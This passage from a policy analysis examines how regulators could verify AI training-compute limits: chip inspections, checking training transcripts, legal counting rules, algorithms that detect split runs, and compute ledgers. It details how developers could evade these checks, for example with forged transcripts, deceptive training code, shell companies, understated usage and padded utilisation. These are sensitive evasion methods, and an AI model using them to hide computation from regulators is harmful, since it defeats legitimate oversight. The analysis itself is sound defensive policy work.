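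Several companies could also share a run so that each contributes only a small fraction of its chips. An international verifier would have to treat all their chips as one stock, which increases the number of inspections. Shavit estimated that catching any run of $10^{25}$ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

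Much of this design was unbuilt when Shavit proposed it. Chipmakers would have to write the logging firmware and make chips that cannot run without it. Governments would need a directory of who owns each AI chip. Hundreds of thousands of older chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds a way, he would exempt some chips from monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check declared simulations by re-running random portions of them, so fewer chips might need to be exempt.

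Checking transcripts without exposing the developer's secrets would also require a computing cluster that both sides trust. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought this would be very hard to arrange between rival states. They judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed, including Shavit's, needed years of research and development.

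### Checking a training transcript

A dishonest developer will submit a false transcript, so the scheme works only if the verifier can recognise one. A government would need as much computing as all the developers use together to repeat every training run in full. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines several checks that need less computing.

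The most reliable of these checks is to re-run one segment of the training. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains it on the data that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Small hardware variations prevent even two honest runs from matching exactly, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. This check takes too much computation to apply to more than a few segments.

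A much cheaper check relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text better than comparable text it hasn't seen. They measure this memorization of a text $d$ by a model with weights $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen texts} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the transcript is honest, memorization of a segment's data should jump at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Testing 1% of the data at every checkpoint adds only about 1.3% to the cost of the original training.

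A developer might still work backwards from a finished model to a false training history by choosing convenient starting weights or arranging the data to produce that model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues would make the developer derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data would then change both, so the developer couldn't make a false history fit by adjusting the data.

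Shavit had already proposed random starting weights to stop developers from reporting one long run as several short ones. Under such a rule, the ten-job developer couldn't present its later jobs as separate runs, because they start from trained weights. An honest developer fine-tuning an existing model would have the same problem, so the rule would have to let it submit the earlier run's transcript as well.

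Choi and colleagues tested their checks on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| What the developer does | How the verifier can tell |
| --- | --- |
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's early data | The weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memorization of the data listed before it |
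| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memorization of the data listed for them |
| Trains on less data than the transcript lists | Too many of the listed texts show no memorization |
| Adds undeclared data to one segment | The weights move unusually far in that segment, and re-running it gives a different result |

Undeclared data matters most for rules about prohibited mixtures and is the hardest of the four to detect. The memorization test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. In the experiments, re-running a segment revealed the added data, even when it was only 5% computer code mixed into ordinary web text, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. Re-running three of the 18 segments at random finds at least one with added data about 90% of the time if the developer has added data to half of them,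 but only one time in six if it has added data to a single segment, unless the addition is large enough for the verifier to notice the movement of the weights.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as small direct edits to the weights. This is a serious weakness for rules like the one in the laboratory example, where a few documents can matter. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer cannot fix the data in advance. Developers now train most frontier models partly with reinforcement learning, so the verifier would need another way to check that part.

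Re-running a segment can also fail to reveal cheating if the developer's code is deceptive. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A re-run of this code would match the transcript, so the verifier has to confirm that the code really trains the model. The developer has to submit its transcript without knowing all the tests the verifier will run, which helps the verifier. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

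### Re-running random segments of a run

Systems from 2026 rely more on re-running random segments. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer first publishes a commitment to its sequence of checkpoints, so it can't alter them later. A random draw then selects which parts of the training a committee will re-run. The company earns its fee only if all those parts match within a tolerance.

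*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such draws work. If a developer has fabricated a fraction $s$ of the segments, re-running $k$ segments drawn at random catches it with a probability of at least $1-(1-s)^k$, the same formula as for chips. The measurements roughly matched this formula. If 10% of the segments are fabricated, 22 checks give a 90% chance of detection. The draw has to stay hidden until the developer has committed to the entire run, because a developer that knew the verifier had used up its checks could fabricate the rest.

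Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether statistics about each training step could reveal fabricated runs without re-running any steps. None of their statistical detectors could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied genuine statistics. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, though, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining. The verifier used most of that computation to train a reference model for the statistical tests, and re-running steps took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

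*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, links the records in a signed chain, and replays some updates at random. An undeclared update either changes many weights, which makes it easier for a replay to detect, or shows up in the fingerprint. This could close the gap that Choi and colleagues left for small additions of data. Liu and Sharma worked with language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the software made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

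However, the recording software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter the software's protected core. That may be reasonable for their purpose of making published research more trustworthy, but it is a lot to assume about a government with skilled hackers. Their largest model is also about 1/250 the size of the 500-billion-parameter model in the ten-job example.

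### Gross and bias defects

An inspection succeeds only if the inspector picks a false record and then recognises that it is false. The IAEA calls the probabilities of these two steps the selection probability and the identification probability. The sampling formula assumes that identification is certain. This is reasonable for a gross defect, a wholly false record such as a prohibited job reported as something else, but not for a bias defect, in which the cheater falsifies each of many records by a small amount within measurement error. The agency also recognises partial defects, which fall between the two.

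Suppose a developer reports 1,000 jobs of equal size and wants to hide 3% of its total computation, the equivalent of 30 jobs. It can concentrate the falsification in a few jobs or spread it over many. The regulator measures each inspected job with a random error of 5%.

| Share hidden in each false job | Number of false jobs | Inspections for a 90% chance of picking one | Shortfall compared with the measurement error |
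| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30 | 76 | 20 times as large |
| 50% | 60 | 38 | 10 times as large |
| 10% | 300 | 7 | Twice as large |
| 3% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 times as large |

With 76 inspections, the regulator has a 90% chance of finding a job that is wholly false, even if its measurements are crude. If the developer instead understates all 1,000 jobs by 3%, every record the regulator inspects is false, but it can detect hardly any of them. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% across all 76 inspections, the regulator can flag only jobs that appear understated by at least 16%. The chance that at least one of the 76 meets that cutoff is about 29%. Inspecting all 1,000 jobs, with the cutoff adjusted for the larger number, would raise that chance only to about 39%.

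Averaging the same 76 measurements makes much better use of them, giving a z-score of 5.2, provided that they don't share a systematic error. The regulator therefore needs many inspections, which can each be quick, to find gross defects, and precise measurements to find bias defects. The IAEA likewise divides its samples among separate methods for gross, partial and bias defects.

Re-running a training segment is far more precise than reading an electricity meter. In the GPT-2 experiments, it detected a 5% addition to a segment's data, so a developer that added this much code to every segment could fail the first re-run. But the verifier needs the developer's data and training code, and hardware that can reproduce the original training. Without them, it has to rely on coarser measurements such as electricity use, and a large developer can hide a lot of computation within their margin of error.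 For a company that uses $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP a year, a 3% understatement is $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough to train the entire ten-job model.

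## Joining the pieces of a split training run

Inspecting individual chips or jobs exposes a split training run only if one of them contains some trace of the larger run. A verifier can also use billing and usage records to link the jobs that belong together and add up their computation. It first has to know which computation counts toward the legal threshold, and existing rules differ on this.

### What counts toward the threshold

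Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what "cumulative" covers. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

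A provider generally has to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model has produced), unless that data is public. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. A provider that starts from the weights of an existing model must also count the computation used to train that model.

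Under the rule about existing weights, the compute from the ten jobs is added together. Each job of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is already over the EU threshold, so a developer would need smaller pieces to avoid the EU rules, such as ten jobs of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would still add up to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, as work on the same model.

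The EU rules are weaker if ten independent companies run one job each. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the jobs are equal and each company compares its own with all the training the model has already received. The second company doubles the total and the third adds half, so both exceed a third. The fourth adds exactly a third, which is not enough, and later companies add smaller fractions. The ninth takes the model past $10^{25}$ FLOP by adding only an eighth, so it would not become the provider. The Commission calls this criterion indicative and assesses each case individually, but it would first have to find out whether the companies were really independent.

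Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a stricter ratio for US Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. They recommended counting any fine-tuning that used more than 15% of the original training compute, because they found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by about 2% once it reached 14.4%. In the chain of ten equal jobs, this threshold would still exempt the last three. Any such ratio has this weakness because the training compute it is measured against grows with every job, and a running total would avoid it.

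A ratio can also miss small modifications with large effects. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, mentions institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed what a model could do with far less than a third of the original computation.

The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true total is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could report $9.3 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the threshold, and still be within that margin. A verifier who finds that the true total was a fifth over the threshold therefore can't treat this as proof that the report was dishonest.

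California's SB 53, as Rahman describes it, requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The law counts the compute from the original training run together with the compute from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The ten jobs would therefore count as one model if a single developer ran them all. The definition does not make clear whether synthetic data counts.

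A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), which Rahman also analyses, sets separate limits of $10^{24}$ FLOP for training a model and $10^{23}$ FLOP for fine-tuning one. California's vetoed SB 1047 also set a separate threshold of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for fine-tuning an already covered model. A separate limit works only if it applies to the total fine-tuning a model ever receives. Otherwise, ten rounds of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would each be legal under the draft treaty, although together they come to nine times its fine-tuning limit.

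### How much of a model's ancestry to count

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer capabilities without transferring weights. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and uses its outputs to train a "student" with $3 \times 10^{24}$. Together they use $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but under the Commission's guidelines neither model reaches the threshold. The student's total includes the computation used to generate its private training data, but not that used to train the teacher.

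Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, consider this kind of exclusion a serious loophole. They would make developers count everything they spend on a project before the final system is complete. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model from which the developer had partly distilled V3. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines did count teacher models, so the Commission apparently reversed this decision before publishing the final version.

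| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already free and open |
| Abandoned branches of development | Exploratory work and failed experiments do not count | Counts, though basic research is a grey area |
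| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Does not count if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models, through techniques such as distillation, can reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of up to about ten. They caution that this estimate comes from experiments that were not designed to measure the reduction.

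Casper and colleagues accept that counting a model's whole ancestry would add to the regulatory burden and could expose sensitive information. A company's research projects are also never completely separate, so any division of the cost of basic research among its models is partly arbitrary. They exempt existing open models, because the records of how people made them are often inconsistent and anyone can use them anyway. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-trained model and then leaving the earlier training out of its count. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators could still count anything that the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months.

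*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns against writing a separate rule for every technique. New techniques can appear in less than a year, and each definition gives developers a reason to look for designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. The study would instead count all computation that directly contributes to the weights of the deployed model, and list specific exclusions.

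A verifier can also check for inherited weights much better than for training on a teacher model's outputs. If a developer passed weights from job to job, the verifier can compare checkpoints or re-run a segment of the training. But a cloud provider's logs may show only an ordinary file transfer when the developer passed on just a teacher's outputs. It therefore seems sensible to count inherited weights in every case. For teacher models, regulators could require developers to list them in an itemised, auditable report, as Casper and colleagues propose, and accept that such lists are harder to check.

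### Finding out whose jobs they are

A cloud provider can use payment cards and device identifiers to tell that two accounts belong to the same customer. If a developer spreads its accounts over ten separately registered companies, the provider also needs to know who owns the companies. Providers that pool their records under customer codes would have to assign the same code to the same company. Otherwise, one developer with jobs at three providers would look like three customers.

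Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could require cloud providers to identify large customers, much as banks have to. However, they found it unclear whether the AI Act provides legal authority for this requirement or for obtaining data from cloud providers. They also expect providers to resist measures that could compromise their clients' confidentiality.

### Two algorithms for detecting split runs

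Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms that work with such records. The first determines whether a job could be training. It uses the customer's declared purpose for the job and three measurements that a cloud provider can make without seeing the customer's code or data: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed at which the servers exchange data with each other.

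| What the provider finds | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The customer declares the job as training | Training |
| All three measurements reach their limits | Training |
| One or two measurements reach their limits | Potentially training |
| No measurement reaches its limit | Non-training |

For a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of $10^{24}$ at this stage. The limit has to be lower to find the pieces of a split run, because a developer could make each piece much smaller than the legal threshold. The other two limits don't need to be lowered in the same way, because splitting a run into consecutive jobs doesn't make any of the jobs slower.

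Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can't easily disguise training from this algorithm. Adding fake internet traffic, for example, can make a training job resemble something else, but it doesn't reduce the computation or data exchange that training needs. This argument is convincing for the number of operations, but the speed of data exchange is a less reliable sign of training because it depends on the training method.

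The second algorithm takes a customer's jobs and determines whether someone should inspect that customer. It repeats the following steps for every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last.

1. Collect all the jobs that could be training.
2. Find sets of jobs that run one after another, and add up their operations. Flag the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the total divided by the time taken reaches a limit on operations per second.
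3. Find sets of jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data. Add up their operations and apply the same two tests.
4. Combine the consecutive jobs with the simultaneous ones, and apply the tests again.

The limit on operations per second is meant to force anyone who stays under it to train slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model within the limit would take at least three or four years. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations, a three-year minimum gives a limit of about $10^{18}$ operations per second.

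Each of the ten jobs runs at $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second on 10,000 closely connected chips. Even if the developer declares the jobs as inference, the first algorithm labels them all as training, because they exceed all three limits. If the cloud providers know that the jobs belong to one customer, they can see the total pass $10^{26}$ operations with the ninth job. The second algorithm would flag the customer from the first job, because it runs four times as fast as the limit allows.

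The speed limit therefore provides some protection when customer identification fails. If the developer used ten shell companies, no company's total would come near $10^{26}$, but each would still exceed the speed limit, and an inspector could then find that the company's job started from a half-trained model. Staying under the limit by running the ten jobs more slowly, one after another, would take about 3.8 years. Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years or more a success, because the state of the art will have advanced by then.

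Simultaneous jobs are harder to join because groups of servers training copies of one model have to exchange updates regularly. Seferis and Fist would estimate the total traffic from the size of the model and the number of updates, then set the limit a few orders of magnitude lower to be safe. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so a million full updates would mean about a million terabytes of traffic, and a limit a thousand times lower would be 1,000 terabytes. Ordinary training exchanges no data with the outside world, so Seferis and Fist would also treat regular outside traffic from a training job as suspicious in itself.

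However, the algorithm examines one customer at a time, so it can compare simultaneous jobs from different accounts only if the providers have already linked those accounts. A regulator could do better by first searching for heavy data exchange among all customers, then treating those that exchange enough data as one party.

### The assumptions behind the method

The method assumes that only a few cloud providers can host frontier training; that these providers can measure each job without violating their customers' privacy, can identify those customers, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body; and that developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

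Providers already keep billing records and log each job's energy use and its traffic in and out. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build technology into chips that could also confirm a job's code, training data and settings without revealing them.

The paper argues that the method is feasible but doesn't test it on real or simulated records. Some cloud providers have published data on their customers' jobs, and researchers have tried to classify those jobs, but Seferis and Fist note that these datasets don't represent frontier training. The method's power and false-alarm rate are therefore still unknown.

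As printed, the second algorithm would also fail to add up the ten jobs. It collects only the jobs labelled "potentially training", so it would leave out jobs that the first algorithm had confidently labelled "training", though the paper's explanation suggests that this is a slip. The algorithm also takes a list of jobs that are running or waiting to run. A developer that submits each job after the previous one ends would never have more than one on the list, so providers would have to keep finished jobs on it for years.

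A provider would also need a faster way to search. A customer with 40 jobs has about a trillion possible sets of jobs, and the algorithm checks every set whose jobs run one after another. The paper doesn't address this problem, but standard scheduling methods can directly find the series of non-overlapping jobs with the largest total.

### Alarms about ordinary large customers

Neither algorithm checks whether the customer passed a model from one job to the next, so the total includes every job that might be training, even if the jobs are unrelated. A customer that keeps about 5,300 of the example's chips busy for 18 months will reach $10^{26}$ operations, whether it trains one large model or fifty small ones. It could also reach that total without training anything, because a job that answers users' questions counts as "potentially training" once it exceeds a single limit.

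The speed limit could cause even more false alarms. A customer that used 3,000 chips for four hours would exceed $10^{18}$ operations per second, so the algorithm would flag it, even though it would perform less than a five-thousandth of the operations the legal threshold allows. Applying the speed limit only to jobs or series of jobs that last at least a few weeks would remove most of these alarms.

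Seferis and Fist accept a high number of false alarms because they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. They expect the burden to be manageable, since few companies can afford frontier training. That expectation is reasonable at a threshold of $10^{26}$ but not at the draft treaty's $10^{24}$, which a customer would reach with 53 chips in 18 months. University departments and small companies have that many. The problem would grow if regulators kept lowering the threshold to account for better algorithms. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

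A provider could reduce the number of inspections by looking for signs that a model moved between jobs. If one account downloads a terabyte of data when its job ends, and another uploads the same amount just before its own job begins, the first may be passing a model to the second. A single match is weak evidence, because many honest customers start from the same open models and upload files of identical size. Matches at nine consecutive handovers would be much stronger. An inspector could then ask for the checkpoints, which would show whether each job continued the previous one.

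The finished model can also provide a clue if it performs unusually well for the computation its developer reports, and Erben and colleagues suggest investigating such models. Undeclared earlier training would explain that performance, but so would better data or a new training method. The clue is therefore more useful for choosing whom to inspect than for proving a breach.

### Runs spread over many small sites

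Rahman's simulations are the main evidence against relying on these methods. They suggest that training with little communication between sites would let many small sites together carry out a run above existing thresholds. Seferis and Fist had already identified this as the one case in which their method fails, but thought it unlikely at the frontier. The developer in Rahman's scenario also owns its hardware instead of renting it, so no cloud provider would have records to combine.

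Rahman rated six possible countermeasures. The ratings are his own judgement and don't come from tests.

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on everyone else | Does Rahman recommend it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
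| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters with large memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, and when the owner sells or scraps it. It is especially useful against scattered training because spreading a run over many sites wastes computation and so takes more chips. Future chips could also help verify their rough location by replying to coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Chips already in use generally can't do this, and a developer could supplement its registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

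Under the proposed rules, whether a cluster must register depends only on its computing speed. Rahman would add a limit on memory, because a site with more memory can hold a larger model. His limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, although one passage of the paper gives 4,000 gigabytes. He estimates that the limit would make a developer use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of an illegal $10^{25}$ FLOP model by about half. A determined developer could still train the model, but each additional site needs equipment and people, which makes the operation harder to hide.

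Whistleblower programmes take advantage of the number of people involved in a split training run. A developer could train a model in one secure building with a small team, but splitting the run across hundreds of sites requires many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Such rewards are much less effective against a foreign government, whose employees may be out of reach.

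Rahman also recommends financial intelligence, which is not in his table. Investigators would look for unexplained purchases of chips, much as they look for suspicious payments in money-laundering cases. He estimates that exceeding an existing or proposed threshold would take a few million to several billion dollars' worth of hardware, depending on the threshold. A private company would have great difficulty hiding a purchase of several billion dollars, but many companies routinely spend a few million on computers. Financial intelligence should therefore be more useful for high thresholds than for low ones.

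A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection requested because of a specific suspicion. Finding one site could provide evidence about the others, but some training methods can continue after losing a site. Rahman therefore advises coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites, so that the developer can't continue training elsewhere.

Rahman acknowledges that his simulation results are quite uncertain. The largest published run of the kind he studied used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of $10^{26}$. He based his main estimates of efficiency on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large. He is confident that scattered training can exceed the existing thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures for runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The resulting models could also turn out better or worse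 than he predicts.

Some of his assumptions favour the developer. He assumes the developer has enough good training data and is willing to train for about two years, although a longer operation gives investigators more time to find it. But even if the highest figures are too optimistic, regulators can't assume every large run takes place at a large site.

### An excess of jobs just below the threshold

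A regulator can look for signs of splitting even if it can't link any jobs to each other. If the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP had no effect on developers, the number of jobs should change smoothly with size, even near the threshold. Unusually many jobs just below the threshold and unusually few just above it would suggest that some developers are adjusting their jobs to stay under it.

The economist Justin McCrary devised a test for such patterns in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008). The regulator sorts the jobs into narrow size ranges, none of which crosses the threshold. It then fits a smooth curve to the counts below the threshold and a separate one to the counts above it. The test compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the threshold:

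$$\hat\theta = \ln \hat f_{+} - \ln \hat f_{-}.$$

Here $\hat f_{+}$ and $\hat f_{-}$ are the estimated densities of jobs just above and just below the threshold. If developers ignore the threshold, $\hat\theta$ should be close to zero. Dividing $\hat\theta$ by its standard error gives a z-score, and a strongly negative z-score indicates an excess of jobs just below the threshold.

As a simplified example with only two size ranges, suppose cloud providers record 60 jobs between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, and 30 between $10^{25}$ and $1.25 \times 10^{25}$. The ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The difference in log counts is $\ln(30/60) = -0.69$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/30 + 1/60} = 0.22$, so the z-score is about −3.1. Chance alone would produce a result this low about once in a thousand times.

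But large jobs are rarer than small ones, so a modest drop is normal. If honest developers would have produced 50 jobs in the lower range and 40 in the upper one, the z-score is only about −2.1, which is much weaker evidence. McCrary's test allows for this slope by fitting a curve on each side of the threshold.

The test needs many jobs near the threshold. Six jobs below it and three above would have the same ratio as 60 and 30, but a z-score of only about −1. The test is therefore more promising for thresholds around $10^{22}$ or $10^{24}$ FLOP than for $10^{26}$, which few jobs come near. It can detect only developers that keep each job just below the threshold, so it would miss the ten-job developer, whose jobs are each only about an eighth of the US threshold.

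Even a clear excess doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. A company that planned a run of $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could legally shorten it to $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ to avoid the paperwork. The regulator can learn more by running the test twice, once on the sizes that developers report and once on the sizes that cloud providers measure. If the excess appears in both, developers are probably choosing smaller jobs, and some of those jobs may be parts of a split run. If it appears only in the developers' reports, some developers are probably understating the size of their jobs, which the EU's 30% margin makes easy.

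## Accounting for all of a developer's computing time

Methods for linking jobs work only with jobs that someone has recorded. A developer that owns its chips could leave a prohibited job out of the records altogether. To find such omissions, a verifier can start from the chips. Each chip can work 24 hours a day, and the developer has to explain what it did with all of them. A compute ledger is a record that assigns all available chip time either to declared workloads, which are jobs that the developer has reported with their purpose and size, or to idle time. Any time that the developer can't explain is the remainder:

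$$\text{remainder} = \text{installed chips} \times \text{hours} - \text{declared workloads} - \text{idle time}.$$

Consider a year at a site with 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed chips × hours | 876.0 million | 100% |
| Declared workloads | 788.4 million | 90% |
| Idle time | 61.3 million | 7% |
| Unexplained remainder | 26.3 million | 3% |

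At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP a year. A remainder of 3% is enough for $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ and equivalent to 3,000 chips doing unreported work all year.

Even an honest company will have some computing time it can't account for, because jobs crash, machines restart and logging software misses things. Unaccounted time is not in itself evidence of a breach, but the developer has to show that there is too little of it for a breach to have occurred. Scher and Thiergart, who call this approach compute accounting, warn that this is non-trivial to show for most ways of classifying what chips do.

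### How precise the ledger has to be

Detecting a smaller prohibited run requires a more exact ledger. The last column below gives the largest standard error at which the verifier could still detect a hidden run with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Detection at that level requires the run to be about 2.5 times the standard error.

| Size of the hidden run | Share of the site's yearly computing | Largest standard error of the ledger |
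| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 0.79% | 0.32% |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 0.079% | 0.032% |

An error of 3% seems achievable with decent records, but 0.3% would be very demanding, and 0.03% is probably out of reach at a site this large. The requirement also gets stricter as a developer adds sites, since it could take a little time from each and combine it in one run. With five such sites, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP is only 0.16% of the total. Keeping records for longer doesn't solve the problem, because most ledger errors are systematic, such as logging software that misses 1% of chip time every month. (A developer could also save up a small remainder from each month, so the verifier has to test the running total.)

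A developer can hide computing even when it accounts for every chip-hour. Suppose it declares a job of 10 million chip-hours at 36% utilisation. If the job can actually run at 40%, it needs only 9 million, and the developer can use the other million for something else. Padding every declared workload in the example in the same proportion would free 79 million chip-hours, three times the visible remainder. To rule this out, the verifier needs to estimate the best utilisation each job could have reached, given the workload and a description of the machines. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

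The verifier can reduce the uncertainty with positive evidence, which shows what a chip did, or negative evidence, which shows that a chip could not have been used in a prohibited run.

### Re-running declared workloads

The most direct positive evidence comes from re-running parts of randomly chosen jobs, as with segments of a training run. The verifier should pick a random chip and a random moment, then ask for the job that was running there. Each entry's chance of being picked then equals its share of the declared time. In the example, false entries that hide $10^{25}$ FLOP take up about 0.9% of the declared time, so about 260 picks give a 90% chance of finding one. Splitting the hidden run among thousands of small entries wouldn't help the developer, because their combined share would stay the same.

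Re-running an answer to a user's question should be easier than re-running a segment of a large training run, because it takes far less computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* identifies differences between types of chip as a key obstacle to repeating training exactly, and proposes a remedy that includes training at a higher numerical precision. Without such a remedy, the verifier must either use the same type of chip as the developer or accept larger differences in the results, within which the developer might hide changes.

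Re-running also requires a mutually trusted cluster, which Scher and Thiergart thought rival states would struggle to arrange. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design intended to work without any chip that all parties must trust. It relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines.

1. Taps on the developer's network record what goes in and out of its servers, and compute a signed hash of each record.
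2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The developer keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer has to enter the matching records into a secure room with no connection to the outside.
4. Computers in the room check the records against the hashes and re-run the work. They release only the facts that both sides agreed to disclose beforehand.

Several simple devices from different suppliers would compute each hash, so a single sabotaged device would produce a mismatch. Cankaya's requirements are that the equipment work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The design is still a working draft, which Cankaya published to attract corrections. It depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop the developer from rewiring the taps.

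A mismatch between a record and its hash could come from cheating, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flips one bit. Cankaya therefore proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and having the two sides agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches. Without such a procedure, a cheater can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, or the agreement can collapse over innocent errors.

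Cankaya doubts that totals and shares are worth verifying on their own. A government might want to allow only approved models or ban certain uses of them, and it could learn little about compliance with such rules from the total training compute or the share of computing spent on training. Cankaya would therefore capture evidence that identifies every computation by a model. This is a good argument for detailed records if the rules are that detailed. For a cap on a total or a share, detailed records are useful mainly because they make the ledger entries harder to fake.

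### Chips that cannot join a large run

Evidence that most chips could not have taken part in a large training run could spare the verifier from finding out what those chips did. Groups of chips that train copies of one model have to keep exchanging updates, whereas a group that answers users' questions only has to receive questions and send back answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting interconnects so that a group of, say, 128 chips has fast internal connections but an outside connection too slow for training updates. The verifier could then record these chips in the ledger as unavailable for any large run, without seeing the developer's code.

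The group could still train a model on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100-class chips perform $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a year. This is a sixth of the EU threshold, but the group would exceed the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ in about seven and a half months, and its fine-tuning limit of $10^{23}$ in just over three weeks. Interconnect limits are therefore better suited to enforcing high thresholds than low ones.

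For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype under the supervision of Scher's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They first estimated how much traffic a large model needs. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of updates takes up about 1.3 terabytes. If each group of chips exchanges updates every ten seconds, it needs a connection of roughly $10^{11}$ bytes per second. A group of 72 chips that answers questions needs only about $10^6$ bytes per second, a hundred thousand times less.

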